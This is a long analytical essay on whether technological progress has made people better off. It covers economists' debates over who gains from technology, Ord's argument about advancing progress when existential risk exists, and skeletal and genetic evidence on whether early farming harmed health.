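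Governments have steered technology in other areas, for example with clean-air laws that forced carmakers to develop cleaner engines. But nobody can measure how many jobs an unfinished invention will create, whereas an inspector can measure a car's exhaust. The book acknowledges that effects on wages are harder to judge than effects on the climate.

Critics on the right take this difficulty as a reason to leave innovation alone. Corbin Barthold, in Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, asks why these economists should predict the course of invention better than the planners who obstructed nuclear power. City Journal adds that the book's worst cases involve state coercion, since royal courts enforced serfdom and Egyptian soldiers marched labourers to the Suez Canal, yet the book would give officials more power. The historical point does little to weaken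 the book's argument, because Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, counts laws and the way officials enforce them among the institutions that determine who gains, and uses slave-owning Barbados as an example of bad ones. The objection to giving officials more power is stronger, because they could also use it to help employers instead of restraining them.

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, criticizes the book from the other side. In *Economists Being Economists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that saying none of this was inevitable is a truism and doesn't show that any particular alternative was possible. He points out that, by the book's own account, firms adopted technology that suited workers when scarce labour and strong unions left them little choice. He therefore thinks the book should have confronted the power of large corporations instead of appealing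 to better choices. His objection to the word "choice" seems right, but it doesn't undermine the book's claim about bargaining power and may even strengthen it.

Smith proposes letting firms invent what they like and sharing the proceeds afterwards, through wage subsidies or bargaining across whole industries. The political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that the proceeds will be shared. *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (Farrell 2024) argues that people whom a technology enriches can use the money to influence politicians, journalists and public opinion, and so protect the arrangement that enriched them. Farrell cites research finding that American judges who attended economics seminars paid for by right-wing foundations ruled differently for years afterwards, as did colleagues who had not attended.

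Acemoglu puts the same idea in a diagram. One axis shows the welfare of the rich, the other that of the poor, and a curve marks the best combinations a society can reach. Laws and unions move a society along the curve, and so does its choice of technology. At one end the curve bends back and both groups lose, because total output falls if firms automate even tasks that people do better. In this model a society can't first maximise output and then decide how to divide it, because the way it produces already favours one group, and that group will have more say in later decisions. This is a coherent reason to expect delay, but how long the delay lasts is a question for history. Britain did extend the vote in the end, against the wishes of many who had gained from the old system.

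### The people alive at the time

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, directly rejects the transition claim in an essay on technological change. He argues that the two largest technological changes, farming and industry, harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected. He doesn't dispute the eventual benefits, but he says farming first brought around ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, and industry brought about a century of factory injuries, pollution and disease.

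Manheim allows for exceptions. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control helped people from the start, and refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles probably did too. He argues that some technologies do good directly, while others change how people produce things or coordinate, or give one group more power. A vaccine makes a child safer within a month without giving anyone else control over the child's family, whereas a plough that yields a surplus produces food that a lord can seize and an army can eat. Acemoglu and Johnson make a similar point about windmills, though Manheim applies it to whole societies rather than to wages.

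The argument is weakest where he extends it beyond his two main cases. He acknowledges that farming and industry can't test the idea because they gave it to him. To find more cases, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it listed farming, writing, iron, fossil fuels, and a combined entry for electricity, computing and telecommunications. He then asked about their near-term effects, but the answer covered only capabilities, such as cheap strong tools. So he asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been "net negative" for most of the people immediately affected, and ChatGPT gave one for all five.

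Manheim admits that this question is leading and that the chatbot was further biased because it knew his earlier work. He deserves credit for saying so, but the test is still flawed. Someone could build a plausible case against bicycles, so asking for a case shows whether an argument exists, not whether most people lost. He also left out fire and language, for which there are no data, and concedes that this might be cheating, since both probably helped. Of the five cases that remain, two have substantial evidence and three are supported only by an argument.

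His claim that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840 also looks wrong. Cotton was the most mechanised industry, and in 1820 its factories employed about 126,000 people in a country of some 14 million. Factory work grew fast after that, but not to six million people by 1840. Perhaps the figure refers to the share of workers in all manufacturing, most of whom worked in small workshops or at home. If so, far fewer people worked in factories than his argument suggests, though factory smoke affected many others.

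One reader of the essay objected that electricity and telecommunications spread smoothly, helped people as soon as they were connected, and did little harm to those still waiting. Manheim conceded that electrification was arguable, but thought it a far smaller revolution if computing is left out. His answer is not very satisfying, because electricity changed production in almost every industry, so by his own explanation it should have hurt people first. It did cause fires, which insurers and engineers reduced, but no one has described a generation that electric power made poorer. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, notes that electricity took decades to raise productivity much because whole systems had to change. Its largest gains therefore came late, but without a long period of losses beforehand.

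The same reader asked how many of the harms of industry were new. Deaths had outnumbered births in large cities since Roman times, and poor families had always put their children to work. A bad life in Manchester in 1840 is evidence of harm from the transition to industry only if the same people would have lived better without the factories. Manheim replied that the extra harm in places that industrialised early was huge and well documented.

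Another reader suggested that modern institutions might handle a disruptive technology better, as Norway handled its oil better than many poorer countries did. Manheim thought Norway did better mainly because oil was a smaller part of its economy, but he agreed that institutions matter and that regulation had ended the worst abuses of early industry. If so, large technological changes need not cause harm, and how often they did in the past is a poor guide to how often they will under different laws.

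Whether gains really do come late, and for these reasons, depends on a few claims about the past:

- Early farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them, and remained so for many generations. Manheim's longest period of harm depends on this.
- The pay of British workers lagged well behind output per worker for decades. Otherwise Acemoglu and Johnson have no large gain for employers to have kept.
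- Machines and factories caused much of the hardship of those decades. Britain also had a long war, bad harvests and an unusually fast rise in population.
- Wages later rose because workers had new tasks and more power, and not simply because productivity began to grow faster.
- Farming and early industry were typical of large technological changes. If electrification is just as good an example, the record is mixed.

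## The case that the record is too short and cannot rule out disaster

The optimists and their critics disagree about who gained from technology and when, but nearly all think people live far better now than in 1800. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, agrees but questions how far back the improvement goes. If life has been getting better for as long as people have accumulated knowledge, more knowledge will probably make it better still. But if it has been getting better for only a few centuries, the improvement could be peculiar to an unusual period.

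### A few good centuries

Most of the usual evidence starts too late to distinguish these possibilities. Karnofsky wrote down the starting date of nearly every figure in the part of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* arguing that the world has improved. Only 6 of the 73 begin before 1700, and only one, for the size of the world economy, begins before 1300. He doesn't fault Pinker, whose subject was the period since the Enlightenment, but a reader who sees only such charts could easily mistake a recent trend for a permanent one. In the few longer series on Our World in Data, child mortality and height look flat before 1700, and income per person rose only slightly.

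The evidence for earlier periods is much thinner. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky guesses that life got noticeably worse when farming began, mainly because of how people came to live together. Foragers who move camp every few weeks can't accumulate much wealth and tend to have only temporary leaders. Settled societies more often had permanent rulers, and some had slaves. He found no clear benefit to the average person at the time that would have made up for this.

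He calls the next period, from the first farmers to about 1300, the "mystery period". Incomes seem to have risen at some point before the year 0 and then stayed level for about a thousand years. Child mortality shows no improvement from about 400 BCE, and slavery shows no clear trend. People put up larger buildings and made better tools, but that could mean they were becoming richer and more powerful without being better off.

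Karnofsky drew his view as a single line on a chart, showing average quality of life over the past 300,000 years. Plotting it by year was almost useless, because nearly all of the chart covered foragers about whom we know very little. He instead arranged everyone who has ever lived along the bottom in order of birth. The height of the line is mostly the logarithm of world income per person, so every doubling of income counts equally.

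On income alone, the line would not fall when farming began. To make it fall, Karnofsky assumed that 75% of people before farming lived in nomadic, fairly equal bands, and he counted living this way as equal to having four times the income. The 75% is the midpoint between the view that almost everyone lived like this and the view that only about half did, because foragers beside rich rivers could also settle down. He admits the bonus was "somewhat arbitrary" and that he wanted foragers to stay well below people today because he believes they were worse off.

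The bonus is large, since a fourfold income is two doublings and the 25-fold rise in American income since 1820 is between four and five. With a twofold bonus, the gap between a nomadic forager and an equally poor farmer would be half as big, and a large enough bonus would put foragers above us. The fall in the line therefore reflects Karnofsky's opinion and isn't evidence that farming made life worse.

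Karnofsky also says he could change his mind quickly. Some archaeologists put prehistoric life expectancy near 20 years, while studies of living foragers suggest about 35. If the lower figure is right, health may have improved slowly through most of history, and he would again have a stronger default expectation that further advances will help. Good data on happiness could instead persuade him that foragers lived better than we do and that technology has done more harm than good.

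His more modest conclusion, that nobody has shown a long and steady improvement, seems right. An optimist can answer that the last two centuries are the relevant ones, because earlier societies had no modern science and little schooling. That choice of reference class is reasonable, but it leaves a single episode that is still under way.

### Moving progress forward by a year

The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, raises a problem that would remain even if life had improved steadily since the first humans.

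Ord begins with a curve of people's quality of life over time, which science, technology, the economy and moral norms have generally pushed upwards. He then imagines a burst of effort that puts all of these a year ahead of where they would have been. This moves the curve one year to the left. Because the curve rises, people are then better off in each year than they would have been, which is the ordinary economic case for faster progress.

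But humanity will end at some point, and the result depends on whether that point moves too. Suppose humanity has five years left and each year has a value.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 70 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 80 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | none | 60 |

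If the end date stays where it was, as it would with an asteroid or the death of the sun, people skip the year worth 10 and get an additional year worth 20. If progress itself brings the end forward, for example by leading sooner to a weapon that kills everyone, people skip the year worth 10 and get nothing in exchange. The fifth year is then empty, but they lose only the 10, because they already had the fifth year's 18 in year 4.

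Ord puts this more generally in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Let A be the value of the skipped year, B the value of the years that happen either way, and C the value of the additional year. Without the burst of progress, the future is worth A + B. With it, if the end date is fixed, the future is worth B + C, a gain of C − A. If the end instead comes a year earlier, the future is worth only B, a loss of A. B cancels out, so the gain or loss doesn't depend on how long the future is or what happens in the middle of it.

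The result depends on adding up the value of each year. In the table, an earlier end raises the average value per year lived from 14 to 15, so someone who cares only about the average over everyone who will ever live could prefer the shorter future. Ord's framework leaves out such views, which oddly imply that people should want to skip any year that is worse than average, however good it is.

### What welfare data can't reveal

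The last two rows of the table are identical for four years. A historian in year 4 with perfect records of wages, heights and deaths could not tell which row describes the world. This is why Ord says the historical data on welfare could be "entirely moot". He accepts the aggregate claim, but it is compatible with both kinds of ending.

Ord's point concerns research on whether life has improved, and other parts of history may still help. The invention of nuclear weapons, for example, is evidence that technical progress can create new ways for humanity to end, which data on child mortality could not have shown.

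He thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models usually have no end date, so another year always replaces the one skipped. Jones and Summers, for example, count a one-year lead as a permanent gain.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he states that he is not arguing against progress. He also doesn't claim that standing still would be better. In the example, five years at a constant 10 would be worth 50, less than even the shortened future. Standing still would be better only if it also delayed the end long enough to give people more than six such years.

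Someone who doesn't know which ending to expect can still work out when the gamble is worth taking. If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected gain from moving a year ahead is pC − A, which is positive when p is greater than A/C. In the table, A/C is one-half. If humanity's last year would be ten times as good as the present one, p only has to be above 10%.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an online reply to Ord, relies on a similar idea. It argues that a civilisation that lasts until some outside event destroys it has probably spread widely and governed itself well, so most of the value at stake is in futures with a fixed end, and people should act as if they were in one. But on Ord's formula only the last year counts, so a very long future isn't enough. The essay also concedes that self-inflicted endings might be much more probable. If they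 were 15 times as probable as fixed ones, p would be 1/16, and the last year would have to be more than 16 times as good as this one for faster progress to be worthwhile. It might be, but the case for progress would then depend on a guess about the remote future, and two centuries of rising life expectancy do little to support that guess.

### Could progress make humanity safer?

Ord's example assumes that progress can bring the end closer but can't delay it. Technology does seem able to protect people from natural dangers, for instance by deflecting an asteroid, but the risk of extinction from them is small. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate this risk from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the odds of surviving that long would be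 worse than one in a million. Using the longer history of the genus *Homo*, they conclude that the yearly risk is probably below one in 870,000.

If faster progress removed all natural risk one year early, it would save at most about 1/870,000 of the future. Assuming future years are about as good as this one, that would make up for a lost year only if humanity would otherwise last more than 870,000 years.

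A much better objection is that progress might also protect people from dangers they create. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) considers risks that last as long as a society remains at a given level of technology. If a society faces five dangerous years, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, followed by safety, its chance of getting through is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If it skips one of those years, the chance rises to about 92%, because that year's danger disappears along with its benefits. Ord grants that skipping some risk in this way could reverse his result.

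The argument applies less easily to risks that come from the act of inventing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. Five draws carry the same total risk at any speed, but with faster drawing any fatal ball comes out sooner, as in the last row of the table.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall. In one of their illustrations, leaping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. They also note that stopping wouldn't be safe if dangerous technologies already exist, since even a small yearly risk makes disaster nearly certain if it never ends. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

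This makes it plausible that faster progress could be safer, but only if yearly risk eventually falls towards zero and governments spend roughly the right amount on safety. If yearly risk doesn't fall towards zero, catastrophe comes at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of surviving indefinitely drops to zero.

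### Caring less about the distant future

Someone could accept Ord's table and still argue that later years should count for less. In the last row, people gain 2 in each of the first four years and lose 18 in the fifth. The gains and the loss balance if each year counts for about a quarter less than the year before. If the end is more distant, a much lower discount rate is enough. With the same steady rise over 200 years, discounting by 1% a year is more than enough to make the leap worthwhile.

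So the reply's arithmetic is correct. Ord agrees that a dollar should count for less later, when people will probably be richer and need it less. But his curve measures how good life is, and he sees no reason why a later person's suffering should matter less. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to somebody else. In the Forethought essay, he objects that progress would then be good only because society neglects the people who come last. Those people would be like the grandchildren of farmers who pumped the wells dry.

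Discounting the future doesn't always favour faster technological development. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth when extinction risk rises with output, notes that a higher discount rate gives less weight to future benefits as well as to future risk.

The answer can depend on how much weight we give the future. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, weighs the historical benefits of science against the danger that it will let more people engineer deadly viruses. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The benefits would still outweigh the new dangers if those dangers killed fewer than about 0.15% of people each year, or some 12 million at today's population,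 and could never end civilisation. The best forecasts he found put annual deaths well below that level.

The possible end of civilisation makes the answer uncertain. Clancy used a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions, debated long-run risks. He calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, speeding up science is a mistake on the specialists' figures if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, while on the superforecasters' figures the future would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but both calculations use the same benefits drawn from history.

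### Advancing some technologies before others

Ord's example moves everything forward together, which no real policy does. A government can pay for vaccine research while restricting work that makes viruses deadlier. Although Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for speed, they agree that this may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

Ord is open to this approach, but he points out that it gives up the argument for progress in general. It may also imply that some technologies might need to be delayed, which enthusiasts would dislike. If moving everything forward does harm on balance, while moving vaccines and better institutions forward does good, then moving the rest forward must do more harm than moving everything forward.

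It's also hard to know in advance which technologies will be harmful. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, wrote that useful and harmful techniques are so entangled that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought even military secrecy lasts only perhaps five years. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives the example of the early nuclear physicists, who might have foreseen large explosives but learned only later that their work would lead to weapons able to destroy cities.

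Von Neumann may be too pessimistic. Clancy replies that even a few years' delay could be very valuable if a defence arrives in the meantime. But to use those years, a government has to judge which technologies are dangerous and which protect against them, and the average benefit of past technology is almost no help with that.

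## Whether farming made people less healthy: the evidence of skeletons

Manheim says people had worse health for ten thousand years after farming began, the longest period of harm he describes. Almost all the evidence for this claim comes from bones and teeth.

### How a skeleton records childhood

Permanent teeth form during childhood, and their enamel builds up in layers from the tip towards the root. If a child falls seriously ill or goes hungry, the cells that make enamel slow down and leave a groove where the enamel is too thin. The body never repairs enamel, so the groove lasts for life, and its position on the tooth shows roughly how old the child was when it formed.

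The porous patches on skulls form when a child is short of healthy red blood cells. The marrow that produces these cells expands, and the bone over it becomes thin and spongy. Archaeologists look for the pores on the vault of the skull and in the roofs of the eye sockets. Unlike enamel, bone renews itself, so these patches can heal.

Illness and hunger also slow a child's growth, so archaeologists look at height. They estimate it by measuring a long bone, preferably the femur (thigh bone), and putting its length into a formula based on more complete skeletons.

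### How farming got its bad reputation

Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos's *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984) is a collection of regional studies of skeletons. In many of the regions, signs of infection, tooth decay and poor nutrition became more common as people gave up foraging for farming. These findings challenged scholars' earlier assumption that farmers must have been healthier because populations grew rapidly after people took up farming. According to Discover's *Early Farmers Were Sicker and Shorter Than Their Forager Ancestors*, many researchers were sceptical at first, but the idea that farming harmed health later won wide support.

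Jared Diamond popularized the claim that farming made people less healthy in a 1987 essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. He reported that men in Greece and Turkey averaged 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the last ice age but 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BCE. His other main example was Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois used by people who took up intensive maize farming around 1150 CE. After the change, enamel defects rose by nearly half, porous skull lesions became four times as common, and estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

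The fullest statement of the view that farming made people less healthy is *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011), which reviewed more than 20 studies from around the world. *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health* (Clark, 2011), an Emory University article, quotes Amanda Mummert calling the decline in height and health a "broad and consistent pattern", whatever the place or crop. Research on the Americas seemed to support this view. Meinzer, Steckel and Baten cite a large survey of skeletons by Richard Steckel and Jerome Rose, who found that Native Americans' health and stature had declined over the millennia before Columbus arrived.

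The studies largely agree, but they also use similar methods. If those methods lead researchers to misinterpret the bones, more studies of the same kind won't correct the error.

### The osteological paradox

Wood, Milner and colleagues argued in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that marks of disease on skeletons could be misread as evidence of poorer health. Bones take weeks or months to react to an illness, so a child who dies within days leaves a skeleton that looks healthy, while one who survives may carry the marks for life.

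Suppose that the same fever reaches two villages, each with 100 children, and that the children of the second village are better fed.

| | Badly fed village | Well-fed village |
|---|---|---|
| Children who catch the fever | 60 | 60 |
| Die before their bones react | 50 | 20 |
| Recover, with lesions | 10 | 40 |
| Children who reach adulthood | 50 | 80 |
| Share of adults with lesions | 20% | 50% |

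An archaeologist who dug up the adults would find lesions on half of those in the well-fed village but only a fifth of those in the other, and might conclude that the well-fed village was less healthy. Including the children's graves wouldn't correct the mistake, because the 50 children who died quickly in the badly fed village have no lesions either.

Wright and Yoder (2003), in *Recent progress in bioarchaeology*, identify two problems with judging a population's health from its skeletons. The first is selective mortality, which means that the people who died at a given age were not typical of everyone alive at that age. The second is that people differ in frailty, or how easily they fall ill, and most of those differences aren't visible in skeletons. Selective mortality can also distort comparisons of height. If hardship kills the smallest children, the surviving adults can be taller on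 average than adults in a village where small children survive.

Ages at death can mislead too, because they depend on the birth rate. If half of a village's babies die at birth, everybody else dies at 60, and there are always 100 births a year, the village buries 50 babies and 50 old people each year, and the average age at death is 30. If births have instead doubled over the past 60 years, from 50 a year to 100, the village still buries 50 babies but only 25 old people, and the average is 20, although nobody's chance of survival has changed. Since farming populations grew, the fall from 26 years to 19 at Dickson Mounds may partly reflect more births.

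Cohen was not persuaded, because he thought it unlikely that so many signs would worsen together in so many places if farmers' health had improved. Tooth decay supports his view, since it comes mainly from eating starch and has little to do with surviving illness, but it is a poor measure of general health.

The paradox makes the lesions ambiguous, but it doesn't show that farmers were healthier than foragers. Researchers have not found a general way round it, and more than 25 years later, *Parsing the Paradox* (2019) still describes it as an obstacle to any straightforward reading of past health. Some sites also show gains and losses together. *In the shadow of Moundville*, by Shuler, Hodge and colleagues, examined 11 sites in Alabama and Mississippi from 500 to 1200 CE. As food production increased, mothers seem to have weaned their babies earlier, and people on outlying farmsteads had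 more anaemia, yet the adults who survived appeared better off. The paradox makes it hard to tell whether those adults had better lives or had just been the tougher children.

### Fishers on the Danube

Newer studies rely more on stature, which researchers can measure more consistently than lesions. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adult skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe, dating from about 7100 BCE to 850 CE. Men averaged 171.2 cm among the foragers and 163.4 cm among the first farmers, while women averaged 157.5 cm and 152.0 cm. Women had regained the lost height by the early Middle Ages, but men were still almost 5 cm shorter than male foragers had been.

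A fall of nearly 8 cm is very large, but the foragers were unusual. All of them came from Vlasac and Lepenski Vir, two semi-permanent villages 3 km apart on the Serbian Danube, where people ate a lot of fish. Macintosh and colleagues warn that these people don't represent foragers elsewhere in Europe and seem to have been taller than those further west. Most of the farmers lived hundreds of kilometres away, in what are now Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The study therefore compares farmers with some of the best-fed foragers in Europe.

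Women were shorter at Lepenski Vir than at the other fishing village, which had less contact with farmers. The influence of farming might explain the difference, but so might flooding, newcomers from elsewhere or the small number of skeletons.

### Separating genes from hunger

Migrants whose ancestors came from what is now Turkey brought farming to most of Europe. The farmers' skeletons in a European valley therefore often come from a different people than the foragers' skeletons below them. If the newcomers were genetically shorter, average height would have fallen even if every child had plenty to eat.

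Ancient DNA offers a way to check. Thousands of genetic variants affect height, most by a millimetre or two. Geneticists can add up the effects of the variants a person carries to get a polygenic score, a rough prediction of height from genes alone. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) calculated this score for 167 prehistoric Europeans whose long bones had also survived. They then subtracted the height predicted by each person's score from the person's actual height.

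Foragers were on average 1.96 cm taller than expected from their genes, and people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 1.87 cm shorter. The gap of 3.82 cm (the averages are rounded) was only just statistically significant. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. People in the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages were progressively taller relative to their genes.

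This is tentative evidence that early farmers had harder childhoods, because the genetic scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in height and could have missed much of the genetic difference between foragers and farmers. When Marciniak and colleagues added broader measures of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap that large 12% of the time. The difference between the first farmers and later people fell from 2.21 cm to 0.38 cm. The researchers say this version overcorrects, because it partly counts the same genes twice. The true gap could lie between the two estimates.

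The sample is also small, with 46 Neolithic people and only 23 earlier ones. Given how much individuals varied, a rough calculation from the published averages puts the gap between about 0.2 cm and 7.4 cm before the ancestry correction. A gap in that range could mean anything from almost no decline in health to a serious one.

Geneticists disagree about whether the farmers had genes for shorter height. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reported a "dramatic decrease in genetic height" when farming arrived. But Cox, Ruff and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe*, compared 1,159 skeletons with 1,071 genomes and found that neither measured nor genetic height changed between the last foragers and the first farmers. They also warned that differences in living conditions can look like genetic ones in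 scores built by pooling many modern studies.

*Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025) used DNA and a femur measurement from each of 659 people from western Eurasia. It concluded that Neolithic people were "only modestly shorter" than the foragers just before them, and that at least part of the difference was genetic. The team included Samantha Cox and Iain Mathieson, who also worked on the 2019 study.

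Several things could explain why the Marciniak and Cox teams disagree:

- In 2019, Cox's team used bones and genomes from mostly different people, with only 12 individuals in both sets. Such a comparison can use many more skeletons, but it can't show whether a given person was short for their genes. The 2025 study removed this difference.
- The forager groups differ. Marciniak's 23 foragers include eight from the Upper Palaeolithic, some of them possibly very early, and Europeans had been much taller then. If those eight were 5 cm taller for their genes than the other 15, they would raise the average of the whole group by about 1.7 cm.
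- The measured heights differ even before anyone considers genes. The Neolithic people in Marciniak's sample were about 4 cm shorter than the foragers, while Cox's team found no difference in 2019. Perhaps farming affected some populations and not others, and each team happened to have more skeletons from different ones.

The 2025 study deserves more weight because it includes almost four times as many people as Marciniak's and also matches bones to genes. Still, an "at least partly" genetic explanation allows for some loss from hunger or disease, and Marciniak's wide range is compatible with a modest decline.

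Marciniak's team also tested whether people with lesions were shorter, and found little connection. Relative to the height their genes predicted, the 41 people with at least one sign of stress were only 0.9 cm shorter than the 17 with none, a difference that could easily be chance. The types of lesion also varied by period. Porous skull vaults were common in the Neolithic (15 of 22 people) and enamel grooves fairly rare (7 of 25), but in the Bronze Age the reverse was true. Twelve of 13 Bronze Age people had some sign of stress, although heights had recovered by then. Judging health by enamel would therefore put the worst period thousands of years later than judging it by height.

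### Declines that began before farming

If farming stunted people, they should have become shorter when they began to farm. In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (2023), Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues tracked height over time using 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. They arranged the skeletons by date instead of sorting them into foragers and farmers, because many communities both foraged and farmed for thousands of years.

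| Region | When farming took hold | Stature |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | Gradually, established by about 9,000 years ago | Men's fell from 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then stable; women's fairly stable |
| China | Gradually, from about 10,000 years ago | Stable, except that women's fell after 3,000 years ago |
| Southern Europe | 8,000 to 7,500 years ago | Fell from 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, then stable |
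| Central Europe | Gradually, with migrants from the Balkans | Men's rose from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago |
| Northern Europe | Late, about 4,000 years ago in much of the region | Rose from 7,000 years ago |
| Nile Valley | About 7,500 years ago | No clear trend |
| South Asia | Widespread only after 4,000 years ago | Fell throughout the last 10,000 years |

In southern Europe and South Asia, people were getting shorter long before most of them depended on crops. Europe had also seen an even earlier fall in height. Cox and colleagues give an average of about 174 cm for the first modern men in Europe and 164 cm for the last foragers. That 10 cm fall happened without farming, yet it is about as large as the average gap between foragers and early farmers in the older studies of western Europe that Marciniak and colleagues cite. It is therefore risky to attribute a later fall to crops just because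 the two coincide.

The phrase "before farming" oversimplifies the evidence from the Levant. People there were grinding wild grain and baking bread more than 11,600 years ago, cultivated cereals more intensively from about 13,000 years ago, and had large settlements with grain stores by 11,000 years ago. Men's height was still falling during these developments, but the fall had begun thousands of years before any of them, so farming can't be the whole cause. A defender of the older view could still argue that the fall ended when farming was fully established because the damage had already been done.

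The stability in China is stronger evidence against a universal decline, because people there domesticated local plants over a very long time and migration complicates the comparison less. Stock and colleagues suspect that a slow change was easier on people than the sudden arrival of foreign crops.

A 2025 study links the rise in height in northern Europe to milk. Most adults in the past could not digest lactose, the sugar in fresh milk, but Europeans who kept cattle increasingly carried a gene variant that allows it. In the study, people with this variant were taller by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 1.3 cm, although the variant has no such effect today. Migration is a competing explanation, because herders from the steppe, who carried genes for greater height, moved into the same areas. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, based on more than 1,600 ancient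 genomes, attributes the present height difference between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry.

This evidence makes Manheim's figure of ten thousand years hard to defend as a general claim. Some early farmers probably grew up in worse health than the foragers before them, especially where farming arrived quickly with crops unsuited to the climate. But the average loss of height due to poor health was probably small in Europe, and there is no sign of one in China.

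### What adult height leaves out

A large change in welfare could accompany only a modest change in average height, because the averages above leave out everyone who died before adulthood. *Infant and childhood morbidity and mortality risks in archaeological populations* (Goodman and Armelagos, 1989) found that infants and children were the group most at risk when people changed how they got their food. If farming doubled deaths before the age of two and left everyone else unharmed, adult height might not change at all.

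Adult height doesn't reveal hunger that was brief or came after a person stopped growing. A child who starves for one winter can catch up afterwards, and a famine can kill adults without making them shorter. Farmers who depended on one or two crops may have faced rare, terrible crop failures, while foragers faced frequent mild shortages. If so, height would be a poor guide to which was worse.

Genes hold some evidence about what killed people, because a variant spreads faster when people without it are more likely to die. For *Ancient milk-drinkers were just fine with their lactose intolerance*, Kiefer interviewed the epidemiologist George Davey Smith, who had expected the milk-digesting variant to spread when farming began, because hungry or sick people would have needed milk most then. It spread about 5,000 years later. *The selection landscape* also finds strong selection on immune genes,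 possibly because of exposure to disease in the Bronze Age. Both results suggest that the deadliest conditions came long after the first farmers. The timing is only weak evidence, however, because early farmers could eat milk as cheese or yogurt, and a useful variant can take thousands of years to become common.

Height also doesn't show how hard people worked. Cox and colleagues found that thigh bones became weaker with farming, probably because people walked less, but they may not have worked less, since a woman who spends all day grinding grain may walk very little. *Reconciling stress and health* (Reitsema and McIlvaine, 2014) points out that health also includes mental and social well-being, which are hard to measure even in living people.

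### Foragers in recent times

Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan (2007) compiled the best-known estimates of how long foragers live, using anthropologists' counts of deaths in foraging societies that survived into the twentieth century. They found that life expectancy was low largely because many children died, and that adults most commonly died at around 70. Karnofsky, in *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, notes that their estimates of remaining life expectancy at each age look much like those for Sweden in the 1750s. He finds that 20% of children died before their first birthday and 35% before they were 15, on a crude average of several foraging societies.

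Our World in Data estimates that 43% of children worldwide died before they were five in 1800, when most people farmed. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that farming did not improve children's chances of survival for nearly all of its history. They don't show that farming made those chances worse, because the foragers were not the ancestors of the farmers, and some of the foragers had access to modern medicine or traded for food. Archaeologists also estimate higher death rates for prehistoric foragers, with more than half of children dying before 15 in some cases. Gurven and Kaplan doubted the skeletal estimates, but if the estimates are right, figures for recent foragers overstate ancient children's chances of survival.

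The claim that foragers had plenty of leisure goes back to the 1960s, when the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called them the original affluent society. One of his sources was Richard Lee's estimate that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa worked 12 to 19 hours a week, which counted only the time they spent finding food in the bush. Karnofsky reports that they worked well over 40 hours when cooking, tool-making, childcare and fetching water and firewood are included. Another of Sahlins's sources was an experiment in which nine adults without dependants foraged for a few days. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, worked nearly 70 hours a week.

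Comparing working hours between peoples is therefore almost useless unless the same tasks are counted in both. Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019) avoided much of this problem by studying a single people, the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom had begun to farm. They recorded what people were doing at intervals during the day, and found that those who mostly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, compared with about 20 for those who mostly foraged, and that women lost the most leisure.

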